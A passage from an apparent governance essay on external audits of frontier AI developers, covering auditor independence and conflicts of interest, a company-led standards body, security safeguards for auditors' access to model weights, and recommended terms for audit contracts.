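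Independence rules from accounting will be hard to copy. Accountants often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. An audit firm that served only the six signatories, for equal fees, would get about 17% from each. The firm could take on other clients, or the threshold could be higher for AI audits, but losing one of the six would still mean losing a noticeable share of its fees.

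The pool of experts is small, and many of them own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding a direct stake and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Someone who recently left a developer could still work on a narrow technical question for a lead auditor. A firm might get around these rules by appointing a lead auditor with no conflicts while a conflicted subcontractor did the work, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors personally sign their findings, a practice that has improved financial audits.

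OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning their own standards body. Developers understand their systems better than any legislature does, and could probably write usable tests sooner. But companies that write the standard for their own audits may settle on whatever they already do. The body's approval of an auditor would mean little unless it could withdraw that approval from a lenient auditor over a member company's objection. Even without that power, its standards might still help directors as a list of minimum checks.

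A variant of the Gujarat backchecks could test auditors without creating a new institution. Six companies that all need an auditor at the same time could give two audit firms the same set of anonymised records and compare the firms' conclusions.

### The secrecy objection

Developers have serious reasons to limit what auditors see. An auditor with access to model weights, training methods and descriptions of weak defences is another target for thieves, as is the audit report. A firm that audits several rivals could pass one company's techniques to another, even by accident. Export rules may also forbid foreign nationals on the audit team from seeing certain material.

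Companies already manage this risk elsewhere. In a merger, a buyer's "clean team" can read the seller's confidential records because its members take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar protections for AI audits:

- A few members of the team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises or on monitored devices that the company supplies.
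- Different auditors examine different parts of the company, so that no one person holds the whole picture.
- Contracts make auditors liable for leaks, and professional bodies can punish them.
- The board and relevant executives get the full report, other staff and some government bodies get a lightly redacted one, and the public gets a summary that the auditor confirms is fair.

Software may eventually let auditors test a model without seeing its weights and without showing the developer their tests. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

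These protections reduce the danger but do not remove it. If 40 engineers can read the weights and four auditors join them, there are 10% more people who could be bribed. That might be too much added risk for a single routine audit. It is probably acceptable if the auditors work on site and never hold a copy of the weights, and if their work leads the company to revoke access for ten engineers who did not need it.

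An external auditor, like an internal one, can use permission lists and logs to check most of the security claims that reach a board. The objection is therefore serious for AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits, whose auditors look inside every model, but much weaker for the checks directors need first.

Auditors also need to keep their tests secret from the company. A developer that sees the test questions could train its next model on them, so auditors need an environment the company can't monitor. The company should also agree not to keep the tests or train on them. Auditors can add marked data to the tests, which would help show later whether a model had been trained on them.

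Secrecy is the easiest reason for an executive who wants to avoid an audit to give, and directors may struggle to tell whether it is an excuse. Brundage and colleagues propose sending such disputes quickly to an independent mediator. They also propose that auditors, like accountants, draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses without adequate grounds. Until a mediator exists, the committee can decide each refusal itself. It can ask the security chief for another way to supply the same evidence, such as letting the auditor read the logs in the office instead of taking a copy. A chief with a real security concern can usually suggest one.

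### What to put in the auditor's contract

The companies that signed the accord are due to hire auditors within weeks, so their boards can still influence the terms. The protections that suit a penetration tester's contract apply here too, including a list of refused requests and delivery of the full report to the committee on the day management gets it. Brundage and colleagues describe what a good audit report should contain, and a committee can turn much of that into further clauses:

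- The auditor states the level of assurance behind each conclusion, so that nobody mistakes a written statement from management for something she checked.
- She can widen the scope if she finds something unexpected, and the committee approves the extra cost.
- She records her methods in enough detail for a second auditor to repeat the main steps.
- She names the changes that would make each conclusion out of date, and management has to tell her when one of them happens.
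- The committee can publish a summary without management's consent.

The audit contract should also cover the model weights. A committee could ask the auditor to establish first where every complete copy is and who can read it. The auditor could report this long before finishing the rest of the audit. If the findings differ from what the security chief told the board, the directors will know to ask for more than an AAL-1 assessment.
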